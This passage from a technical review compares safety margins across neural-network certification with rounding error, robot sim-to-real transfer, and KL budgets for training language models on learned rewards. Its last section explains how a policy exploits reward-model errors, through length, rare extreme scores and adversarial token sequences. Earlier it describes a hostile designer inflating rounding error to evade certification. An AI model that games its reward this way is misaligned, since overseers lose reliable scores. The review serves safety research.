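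Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal the problem either. Murray altered the MNIST network so that its rounding errors grew about a millionfold. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier that assumes exact arithmetic still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within distance ε that the network labelled differently. A similarly altered CIFAR-10 network had 370 such cases, or 7.9 percent of its certified images. The search could have missed some cases, so the true counts may be higher.

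Murray's own method certified nothing on the altered networks. It calculates the margin from each network's weights, so the margin grew with the rounding errors. A calculated margin can therefore protect against a hostile designer where a fixed one cannot, but only by preventing certification of the network.

The bound still depends on the machine rounding as the theory assumes. It holds for any order of additions within a sum, but Murray has not extended it to operations that a processor fuses into one step or to specialised AI chips. Murray avoided running the networks in TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library, because it replaces extremely small numbers with zero, which the main theory does not allow for. The method also has a smaller gap of the same kind, because a proof assistant has checked the theory but not the Python program that issues the certificates.

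### Fixed-point arithmetic

Developers can try to remove the gap instead of allowing for it. One way is to make every machine calculate in the same order. *TAO* (2025) mentions software libraries that do this, but notes that they reduce speed and require engineering effort. Another way is to stop using floating-point numbers.

Fixed-point arithmetic stores a number x as the whole number nearest to x × 2^f, where f is the number of binary digits after the point. With f = 16, it stores 1.5 as 98,304. *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (2024) explains that adding two such numbers is ordinary integer addition. This addition is exact, so the order makes no difference unless a sum becomes too large for the format. In an experiment in *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026), 39 of 45 floating-point sums changed with the order of addition,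 while sums in a fixed-point format with f = 16 stayed the same in any order.

Multiplication still needs rounding, because the product has twice as many digits after the point. With f = 16, each rounded product can be off by up to 2^−17, so a sum of 10,000 products can be off by up to about 0.076, slightly more than in the single-precision example. But this bound doesn't depend on the size of the terms, so a designer can't inflate the error by adding huge numbers that cancel, though large weights in later layers can still amplify it. Machines that follow the same integer rules also get identical results, so rounding can't make a network behave differently from one such machine to another.

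The drawback is a narrow range. A common 32-bit version with f = 16 holds numbers up to about 32,768 in steps of 1/65,536. Larger numbers overflow, and numbers much smaller than one step become zero, so developers have to choose a format that suits the network. *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks* (Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues, 2023) automated this choice. Its method looks for the smallest precision that provably keeps the rounding error within a set bound, and it handled larger networks than earlier methods with such a guarantee.

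Kushner, McCleeary and Brain (2026), in *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap*, consider the existing remedies, including fixed-point networks and large error allowances, far too inefficient for practical use. That seems too harsh on error allowances, since Murray's check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop. They instead calculate the leading digits of each number first, and calculate the rest only when a decision depends on them. For many neurons, it is enough to determine whether a sum is positive. In the convolution layers of one test network, the first block of digits settled all but 0.4 percent of the comparisons. The worst case, in another type of layer, took 1,151 blocks because the two numbers were exactly equal. The method still has a significant overhead in software, and the special hardware for it is unfinished.

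### One definition for running and proving

One could also verify the program that runs instead of an idealised network. General-purpose software verifiers can handle floating-point arithmetic, but they do not yet work well on neural network code. Manino and colleagues tried eight of them on 912 pieces of such code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 percent, a wrong one on 3 percent, and none on the rest.

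*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A developer writes the network once, and Lean uses the same definition to run it and to prove things about it. The definition can use exact numbers, intervals, or a model of single-precision arithmetic that is accurate to the bit.

This also guards against mistakes unrelated to rounding. Developers normally export a network to another file format before verifying it, and the exported version may treat the edges of an image differently or apply a mask wrongly. The certificate is then valid for a different network. Such a mistake can change the scores far more than rounding does, and no reasonable δ would cover it.

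TorchLean's bit-level arithmetic is far slower than ordinary Python software. In one test, George and colleagues refined a neural network that controls a physical system, along with a function meant to prove it stable. This step took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in the bit-level arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times as long. TorchLean's own proof methods were also weaker than an outside program's. On 30 robustness problems for MNIST networks, they verified at most 6, while the outside program verified 13, though its results count only once Lean has checked them. To save time, Lean did its checks on these problems in ordinary fast floating-point numbers, which its proof-checking core cannot reason about. On a much simpler digit classifier, TorchLean certified 318 of 360 test images.

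TorchLean can run networks on a GPU, but its proofs don't cover the GPU code or the order in which that code adds numbers. George and colleagues explicitly assume that this code agrees with the Lean definition, and developers can test that assumption. Anyone who needs the speed of a GPU still runs code that hasn't been proved to match the verified network, but knows which assumption they are relying on.

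### Checking every input

If a network has few enough possible inputs, developers can run it on all of them. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for simplified versions of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to steer. ACAS X chooses its advice from a table of situations that needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight computer may have 512 MB. A neural network can compress the table but gets some entries wrong.

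Christensen and colleagues ran the network on every situation in the table and stored the correct advice for each one it got wrong. In use, the system checks this list of exceptions first and runs the network only if the situation is not listed. The system needs no margin, because they found and corrected every error at the points they checked.

The horizontal system has 40 small networks, each covering 53,792 situations. The networks were right in 99.65 percent of cases, and the whole system takes up 4.76 MiB. The vertical system has nine networks, each covering about 4 million situations. They were right in 97.77 percent of cases, and the system takes up 222.83 MiB, nearly all of it for the exceptions. Training took about 77 hours for the horizontal system and 269 for the vertical one.

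Running the network also tests its rounding, but only on the machine used for the test. Christensen and colleagues trained and timed their networks on a workstation. A flight computer that adds numbers in a different order could select different advice when two options score almost equally, so developers would have to repeat the sweep on the flight hardware.

The guarantee also covers only the situations in the table. In flight, the system replaces the real situation with the nearest checked one. The horizontal system has 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing, on average 9 degrees apart, so the real bearing can easily differ from the checked one by 4 degrees. This gap is far larger than any rounding error in an ordinary network.

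A finer grid would have more situations, and the simplified systems already leave out a lot. For example, the horizontal one assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full version would have about 1.2 billion situations per network. The method is infeasible for images, since even a small greyscale MNIST image can take 256^784 different values, a number with almost 1,900 digits.

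An earlier version of Safety Nets, from 2021, did cover the space between grid points. Its developers divided the range of situations into boxes and used a verifier to prove that the network's advice was right throughout each box. They first tried DeepPoly, one of the verifiers that later missed the hidden behaviour in the networks of Szász and colleagues.

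## Robot controllers checked in simulation and run on hardware

Engineers can give a robot and its simulator the same command and measure the gap between where the two end up. No standard limits how much a wheel may slip on a dusty floor, so they can't calculate this gap in advance as they can for rounding errors. But control engineers have a well-developed method for turning a measurement made on that floor into a safety margin.

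### Constraint tightening

A robot's controller is the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. In model predictive control, the controller uses a model of the robot to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step, measures where the robot is and plans again. *Tube* model predictive control adds a second controller, which steers the robot back towards the plan when it strays. Engineers bound the disturbance in a single step and work out how far the robot can stray despite the corrections. That distance is the radius of a tube around the planned path, and the real path stays inside the tube. To keep the whole tube within the allowed region, engineers use constraint tightening: they shrink the region by the tube's radius and make the planned path stay inside the smaller region.

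Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall 200 cm away and has to stop before touching it. In each step of a tenth of a second, slipping wheels can put it up to 1 cm from where the model predicts. The second controller removes a fifth of the existing error at every step. If δᵢ is the largest possible error after i steps, then

δᵢ₊₁ = 0.8 δᵢ + 1, starting from δ₀ = 0.

The error can reach 1 cm after one step, 1.8 cm after two and 2.44 cm after three, but it never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 cm. A plan that stops at 195 cm is therefore safe however long the robot drives. Without the corrections, the error could grow by 1 cm per step and reach a metre after ten seconds.

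The planner has to leave some speed for the corrections. Here they can take up to 1 cm per step, so if the motors can move the robot 10 cm per step, the planner may use only 9 cm.

*Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) uses the same kind of formula for a two-wheeled balancing robot, with a factor of 0.815 instead of 0.8. *System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC* (2021) describes the two most common versions of the method. The first starts from the robot's measured position and increases the margin step by step, as above. The second applies the final margin, here 5 cm, from the first step.

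Both versions rely on the bound for a single step being correct. If the wheels can actually slip 2 cm per step, the error can reach 10 cm, and a robot that plans to stop at 195 cm can hit the wall.

### When no permitted path is left

Engineers who are unsure about the slip could assume a lot of it, but then the robot may be unable to do its job. Suppose the robot is 40 cm wide and has to pass through a 50 cm doorway. A margin of 5 cm on each side leaves one permitted line through the middle, and a margin of 6 cm leaves none. A wheeled robot that runs out of permitted actions can stop and wait for help, which is harder for a drone in mid-air.

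*Dynamic Tube MPC* (2024) describes a hopping robot that has to pass through a narrow gap between obstacles. With a fixed margin, set at the 90th percentile of the errors in a dataset, the planner could not reach the goal. The robot strays less from its planned path when it moves slowly, so the researchers trained a model to predict the size of the margin, called a tube, from the planned motion. With this learned margin, the robot moved fast in the open, slowed down between the obstacles and got through in 20 seconds. The learned margin also covers errors only up to a percentile, so it does not rule out a collision.

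### Measuring the gap on two robots

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), Akella, Ubellacker and Ames developed an early method for measuring the bound instead of assuming it. They used the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a test facility at Georgia Tech, and a four-legged walking robot. Their simulator represented both kinds of robot with the same crude model, which moves forward and turns exactly as commanded.

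Each trial sent the robot to a random place, gave it a random command and compared its position and heading one model step later with the model's prediction. A step was 33 milliseconds for the wheeled robots and 100 milliseconds for the walking one. The largest discrepancy became the bound. For the wheeled robots, it was 0.198 after 600 trials, in a measure that combines metres and radians. These robots move less than 7 mm in one step, so most of the discrepancy was presumably in the heading.

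The sample-size formula used for reactors gives 95 percent confidence, after 600 trials, that at least 99.5 percent of discrepancies are smaller than the largest one observed. The researchers ran 1,800 more trials to check this bound, and it held. They ran only 100 trials for the walking robot, which lowers the share from 99.5 to 97 percent at the same confidence.

The researchers then added a random disturbance, up to the measured size, to every step of the simulation and tested controllers on random obstacle courses. They tried at least ten sets of controllers before choosing one for each robot, with 300 simulated runs to support a success rate of at least 99 percent. Trying many controllers makes a lucky pass more likely, but 20,000 further simulated runs supported the result. On hardware, with no further tuning, the wheeled robots completed all 40 of their courses and the walking robot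 completed all 10. These results are encouraging, but by themselves they rule out only failure rates above about 7 percent for the wheeled robots and 26 percent for the walking robot.

The method's 99.5 percent figure applies to one step, but a run could last 200 steps. If the steps were independent, the chance that all 200 stay within the bound would be 0.995^200, or about 37 percent. A single larger error need not cause a crash, but 99.5 percent is not the reliability of a whole run. The hardware runs were too few to expose this weakness.

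The simulator also drew every disturbance at random, so the errors largely cancelled. A robot with a worn wheel pulls to the same side at every step. With errors of up to 1 cm per step and no corrections, a constant pull can put the robot 100 cm off course after 100 steps, while random errors typically add up to about 6 cm. Constraint tightening covers the constant pull because it assumes the worst disturbance at every step.

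A measured bound also applies only to the environment where engineers measured it. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) reports that a walking robot's measured gap between simulation and hardware differed between environments.

### Letting the margin vary

If a robot is predictable in some situations and erratic in others, a single bound on the gap between simulation and hardware for the whole arena will be larger than necessary in the predictable ones. In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) trained a neural network to give a separate bound for every situation, including those between the sampled points.

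Later work showed that such a bound also has to allow for chance. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested a controller designed to assume that the same command always has the same effect. In a simulator with realistic noise, 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting point ended in a collision. Their method repeats each command many times and bounds the difference between the model and the average result. It adds one allowance for the limited number of repeats and another for the distance to the nearest sampled point.

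Both papers compare a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator, which they assume is close to reality. Neither measures the gap to a physical robot.

### Controllers trained by trial and error

Many robot controllers are now neural networks that learn by trial and error in a simulator. Developers commonly vary the simulated friction, masses and other properties during training, a method called domain randomization, in the hope that the real robot's properties fall within the range. The controller can still violate a safety limit on the real robot, because training only requires it to meet that limit on average across the simulated robots.

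*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) adds a margin to this kind of training. At each step, several simulators with different physical properties predict what happens next. The method multiplies the variance of their predictions by a constant λ and adds the result to the "cost", a score for unsafe behaviour whose expected total has to stay below a limit. The margin therefore grows as the simulators' predictions diverge.

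The researchers tested the trained controllers on a remote-controlled race car (five trials per controller) and a four-legged robot (ten trials). Controllers trained with ordinary domain randomization met the safety limit in simulation but clearly broke it on both machines. Controllers trained with SPiDR met the limit on both machines without losing much performance, and they performed better on the car because they were more cautious and overshot the target less often.

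SPiDR's proof assumes that λ times the disagreement between simulators is at least as large as the gap between simulation and the real robot. But simulators that all leave out the same physical effect will agree with each other and still be wrong. SPiDR did pass one test of this kind, on a simulated race car with effects that the training simulator lacked. Still, someone has to choose λ, and it's hard to know whether it is large enough without data from the real robot.

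In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) looked for a margin in the range of starting conditions. They trained networks to balance a pole on a cart and to fly a quadrotor drone. A network passed if simulated runs gave 99 percent confidence that it would fail in at most 1 percent of cases. They began with a small region of starting conditions, then alternately enlarged it and retrained the network until it no longer passed. The final regions were 6 times the original volume for the cart and 224 times for the drone. Eight networks trained with standard methods, four per machine, all failed the test even in the original region, with failure rates between 2.6 and 48 percent.

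The two early drone networks had passed the test in the small region, but neither could finish its course in a more detailed simulator made by the drone's manufacturer. The final networks finished theirs and then flew the real drone, even with a powerful fan blowing at it. A conventional controller that was mathematically proven stable for a simplified model failed in the wind.

Curcio and colleagues conclude that the size of the verified region indicates whether a controller is ready for hardware. That may be right, but the final networks had also had more training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the region's size. The method also does not specify how large the region must be. Like the pessimistic assumptions in the old reactor rules, it produces a margin of unknown size.

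A controller can also complete its task on hardware and still be unsafe. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robots that handle objects, points out that a controller may place objects as accurately as it did in simulation while exceeding the force limit. A test that records only whether the object arrived would miss the excess force.

### A new controller needs a new measurement

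Engineers measure the gap between simulation and hardware while a particular controller drives the robot. If they use the result to design a better controller, the new one takes the robot into situations where nobody has measured the gap. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) show how badly this can go with a small example in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*.

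A robot starts at a position x between 0 and 1 and must never go below 0. According to the model, a command u moves it at velocity u. Its actual velocity is −(1 + x)u, so it moves in the opposite direction. The test controller always sends the command −0.3. The model predicts that the robot will move towards 0, but it actually moves away, so every test run is safe. In 90 percent of the two-second test runs, the model's error stays below 1.34.

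The engineers now build a controller that keeps a margin of 1.34 against the boundary. It sends positive commands, which the model predicts will move the robot to safety, but every run crosses the boundary. A larger margin makes the problem worse because the controller then sends a stronger command in the wrong direction. Engineers would notice reversed steering in practice, but the example shows that a bound measured under one controller can be useless for the next.

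The remedy is to change the controller gradually and allow for the effect of each change. If r is the current margin and q the error bound measured with the current controller, the next margin r′ has to satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|,

where κ bounds how much the error can grow per unit of change in the margin. With r = 1, q = 1.2 and κ = 0.2, the smallest valid choice is 1.25. The engineers then run the new controller, measure again and repeat. The margin settles close to a fixed value if κ is below 1/3. If κ is 1 or more and the measured error exceeds the current margin, no value of r′ satisfies the condition. This is a real restriction, since the calculated κ can grow exponentially with the length of a run. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) had already used the same idea for robots whose surroundings react to them, so that a new controller also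 changes how others move.

In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) present Dejavu, a method that tests a new controller on recordings of the old one instead of measuring the gap between simulation and hardware. The old controller chooses its actions partly at random. If the new controller would choose a recorded sequence of actions twice as often as the old one would, that sequence counts double. This gives an estimate of the new controller's cost before it has moved the robot. The new controller takes over only if an upper bound on its average cost is below the limit. In their experiments, they capped the chance of ever deploying an unsafe controller at 10 percent, regardless of the number of updates or how bad the simulator was.

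A margin in the simulator still helps, because a controller trained to a stricter limit is likely to pass the test with room to spare, and the test then needs fewer recordings. When random variation dominates, halving the spare room roughly quadruples the number of recordings needed.

The method works only if the new controller resembles the old one, because recordings contain no evidence about actions that the old controller never took. It also assumes that the robot's surroundings don't change over time. Tangri and Calliess tested it on three simulated tasks, with a second simulator in place of the real world, so it has not yet been tested on a physical robot.

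### Robots run by large learned models

Some robots now run on large models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Akella and colleagues could sample random positions on a floor five metres square, but nobody can sample every kitchen, object and instruction in the same way. These robots therefore usually have no measured bound on which to base a safety margin.

Slow computation adds to the gap. Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) report in *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* that one class of these models, which refines each movement over many passes, often makes only one or two decisions per second on a robot's own computer, though a compressed version can exceed 60. The delay also varies, because the model competes with the sensors for memory and the processor slows when hot. A short test on a cool machine may therefore underestimate the gap.

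Operators can instead restrict what the robot can do, most simply by lowering its speed. An arm that moves at 1 metre per second and gets one decision per second travels a metre on outdated information. At 0.25 metres per second, it travels 25 cm. The industrial robot standard ISO 10218 has long set a maximum of 0.25 metres per second when a person operates a robot manually from inside its fence. That limit is older than the large models, so it can't reflect how often they make mistakes.

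There is better evidence for the safety of fenced or monitored areas. If a sensor stops the robot when someone approaches, it has to trigger while the person is far enough away for the robot to stop in time. ISO 13855, a standard for calculating this distance, assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. A robot that takes half a second to stop therefore needs at least 0.8 metres, plus an allowance for a person reaching in. Engineers can measure both walking speeds and stopping times, and neither depends on the model's decisions, as long as the stop signal bypasses the model. But keeping this distance can't protect someone who has to work next to the moving robot.

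A human supervisor can cover some of those cases. If the supervisor takes one second to react, a robot moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 25 cm before it begins to stop. That assumes the supervisor notices the problem at once, which is optimistic after hours of watching a robot work correctly. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* warns that automatic triggers may also fire too late on real hardware, even when the robot normally succeeds.

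Operators would need records of a model's mistakes at a given speed limit to tell whether the limit is low enough. If dangerous mistakes occur independently, 300 hours without one give 95 percent confidence that they happen less than once per 100 hours. This figure applies only to the same tasks, rooms and model version, so the operator has to start counting again after a major update.

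## KL budgets in training language models on learned rewards

Training a language model to get high scores from a second model can make those scores unreliable. The scores are most reliable for the kind of text the language model wrote before this training, and the training changes what it writes. Many chatbot developers therefore limit how far the language model may move from its starting point.

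### Learned rewards and the KL penalty

Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which one they prefer. They use thousands of these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which scores any answer. They then train the language model, called the policy, by reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

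The reward model is the checked abstraction, and the gap is the difference between its scores and people's actual judgement. The gap is adversarial because training searches for high scores, including undeserved ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example of length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons used to train the reward model, it may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy then writes far too much.

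Developers measure how far the policy has moved with the KL divergence from the base policy, which is the model before this training step. For each possible answer x, they take the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability π(x) and its old probability π₀(x), and average over the answers the new policy writes:

KL = Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/π₀(x)).

Suppose the base policy answers a question "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and training shifts this to 90 percent "yes" and 10 percent "no". The KL divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. In longer answers, the divergence adds up across tokens (words or parts of words), so an average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens.

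The usual training objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If one answer scores 2 points more than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of e² (about 7.4) when β = 1 and e⁴ (about 55) when β = 0.5.

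Korbak et al. (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that maximising the reward without a KL penalty makes the policy collapse into a degenerate distribution, such as one that always produces the same top-scoring answer. They interpret training with the penalty as Bayesian updating, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Instead of penalizing KL divergence, developers can cap it or stop training when it reaches a chosen value. The penalty, the cap and the stopping value are all KL budgets. The limit is the KL divergence at which more training starts to make the answers worse, and the budget is a tightened threshold that should stop the policy before it gets there. This limit is unknown when training starts, unlike the 2,200°F limit for reactor fuel.

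### How the true reward rises and falls

Finding the limit by experiment would take an enormous number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

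They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the base policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. In both cases the gold score first rose and later fell while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

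best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

The number a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors erase it. Larger proxies had a smaller b. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, where the KL divergence is about 10 nats.

The formulas also show how much gain a developer gives up by stopping before the peak. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the base policy's level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Stopping at half the peak's KL divergence still gives 91 percent of the largest possible gain on this curve, and 95 percent on the reinforcement learning curve. A developer who knows roughly where the peak is can therefore stop early and lose little of the gain.

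In the same experiments, an explicit KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It only made training settle earlier, so choosing the penalty coefficient β had the same effect as choosing when to stop. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a budget that suits one method is a poor guide to the budget for the other.

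Later studies found similar curves in other settings. Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

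The newest work asks how large a budget the comparisons can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2sM)}).

K is the budget, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true rewards, and s the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, a larger budget cannot raise this ceiling and risks overoptimisation. Nobody knows s, so the formula doesn't give a budget in nats, but it shows how slowly the budget should grow with M. Doubling a large set of comparisons justifies increasing the budget by only about ln 2, or 0.7, nats.

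Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak reward, compared with 99.0 percent for ln M and 80.3 percent for √M. The slow growth is therefore better established than the exact formula. The theory assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, but did not train a policy.

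All these experiments use a model in place of people, so they leave out the difference between the answer a person marks as better and what that person wants.

### What a budget of K nats guarantees

A KL budget also limits kinds of harm that the reward model ignores. Suppose the base policy does some harmful thing with probability p, and the trained policy does it with probability q. Sorting all answers into "harmful" and "harmless" cannot increase the KL divergence, so a budget of K nats implies

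q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ K.

The sum q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) is never below −ln 2, and −(1 − q) ln(1 − p) is never negative. Putting in these lowest values leaves q ln(1/p) − ln 2 ≤ K, or

q ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

If the base policy produces an event once in a million answers, ln(1/p) is about 13.8, and a budget of 1 nat gives an upper bound on q of 12 percent. Solving the first inequality exactly gives 9.5 percent, which some policy reaches. A budget of 10 nats raises the 12 percent bound to 77 percent.

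The guarantee holds for every policy within the budget, whatever the reward model's errors and however strongly training exploits them, so it covers an adversarial gap. But it limits rare events only weakly. Keeping the one-in-a-million event below one in a thousand would require a budget of about 0.006 nats, which leaves almost no room for training. The budget must be this small because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the policy's answers. Making something a million times as likely adds only 13.8 nats, and a policy that does it in a small share of its answers uses only about that share of the 13.8 nats.

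Developers normally average the KL divergence over many prompts, so the policy can also use its whole budget on a few of them. With an average of 1 nat, it could produce the one-in-a-million event every time on 7 percent of the prompts and leave its other answers unchanged. Training pushes the policy toward this if the reward model overrates the harmful answer only on certain prompts.

The guarantee also needs a value for p. To be 95 percent confident that p is below one in a million, a developer would have to read about 3 million answers from the base policy without finding the event, according to the sample-size formula for reactors. Nobody has such a bound for most kinds of harm.

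### Capping the probability ratio

A cap on the ratio between new and old probabilities gives much better protection. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed the quantilizer, a method with such a cap. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer ranks the base policy's possible actions by score and samples from the top tenth in proportion to their base probabilities. Each action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as before and all others become impossible, so no event becomes more than ten times as likely, and the expected harm is at most ten times the base policy's. Best-of-10 sampling has the same cap. If the base policy gives a harmful answer with probability p, the chosen answer is harmful with probability at most 10p,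 because it can be harmful only if at least one of the ten samples is.

Best-of-10 sampling has a KL divergence of 1.4 nats from the original model, and it raises the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most one in 100,000. Another policy with the same divergence could raise it to 13 percent. A developer who knows only the KL divergence can't tell these two policies apart.

The blog post *when to use quantilization* explains Taylor's further result that, among all policies that respect a given cap, the quantilizer gets the highest expected score. This makes it the natural choice for a developer who doesn't know which high-scoring actions are harmful but knows that the base policy rarely takes them. If ten times the base policy's harm is too much, the cap has to be lower, which also reduces the gain in score.

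The cap also weakens when an agent makes several decisions in a row. If it samples from the top tenth at each of six steps, a harmful sequence of six actions can become a million times as likely. Best-of-n is also slow, because the base policy has to write n complete answers for every one it delivers. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 answers per prompt. Once trained, a policy needs far less compute to run, which is a large part of why developers accept the weaker guarantee that training gives.

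### Rare answers with enormous scores

Even if high-scoring answers stay rare, a few can score so high that they dominate the average reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely in this way when the base policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

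Suppose an answer from the base model scores above t with probability 1/t³. A policy that scores above 1,000 on one answer in 100 raises the average reward by over 10 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the base model. A policy that scores above a million on one answer in 100,000 achieves a similar gain with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. By aiming for rarer and higher scores, a policy can reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence. If the probability of scoring above t is instead e^−t, a light tail, both policies have a divergence of about 10 nats.

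When a policy's high scores come from errors in the reward model, it earns a huge reward while its answers are on average no better than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist but do not prove that training will find them.

They also prove that if the error and the true value are independent, both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without bound. Independence is a demanding assumption. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but scores mediocre ones with noise that averages out to zero. If the noise varies widely enough, the highest scores go mostly to mediocre answers whose errors happen to be large and positive.

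To see which case applies, the researchers used an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. The distribution of rewards looked close to a bell curve, with a light tail. The tail was less clear for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The researchers also searched directly for high-scoring sequences. The best one scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, but it was so improbable that producing it in 1 percent of answers would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

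Light-tailed errors that are independent of answer quality should not make gold scores fall, yet the scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the errors there were not independent, because answers that exploit a reward model's mistakes also tend to be bad.

A light tail in ordinary samples also does not rule out extreme scores under a search. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a policy to attack a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, by sending it token sequences that did not have to form readable text. When training included a KL penalty, the attacked model's scores developed a heavier upper tail than a bell curve. These scores rose as the policy moved away from its base, while the scores from a second, independent reward model rose and then fell. As with the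 image classifiers in the first section, random sampling had revealed little about what a search could find.

### Chi-squared and Rényi penalties

The KL divergence counts a millionfold increase in probability as 13.8, because it averages the logarithm of the ratio. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, minus 1, so the same increase counts as 999,999. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use it to prove a guarantee about the true reward. They assume that under the base policy, the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation of r, and that the trained policy does only things that the base policy sometimes does. If the proxy reward rises by P standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least

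(P − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r

standard deviations. Take r = 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 4. The square root is then 1.2. If the proxy gained 1.5 standard deviations, the true reward gained at least 0.375, but if the proxy gained only 1, the true reward may have fallen by 0.25. The developer can therefore check after training whether the gain was large enough for the distance moved. The formula also gives a rule for the strength of the penalty, which is proportional to √(1 − r²): the worse the proxy, the stronger the penalty.

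The guarantee depends on r, and estimating r requires samples of the true reward. A developer who believes that r is 0.9 when it is 0.8 will set the penalty too low, at 0.44 instead of 0.6.

In a language model experiment that used a larger reward model's score as the true reward, the base policy scored 16.37, and training with no penalty reduced this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81, and the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94 with less variation between runs. Using either penalty made a far larger difference than the choice between them. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best setting for each penalty using the true reward, which a developer normally cannot see.

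The researchers found a larger difference in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy looked close to it, but the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. Because comparing actions step by step misses this drift, the researchers instead penalised differences in how often the policy reached each situation and took each action there. With a chi-squared version of this penalty, the true reward improved from −72.6 to −47.6 (in thousands), while a KL penalty on the actions left it at −73.4. The two approaches are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but not for language models that work through long tasks with tools.

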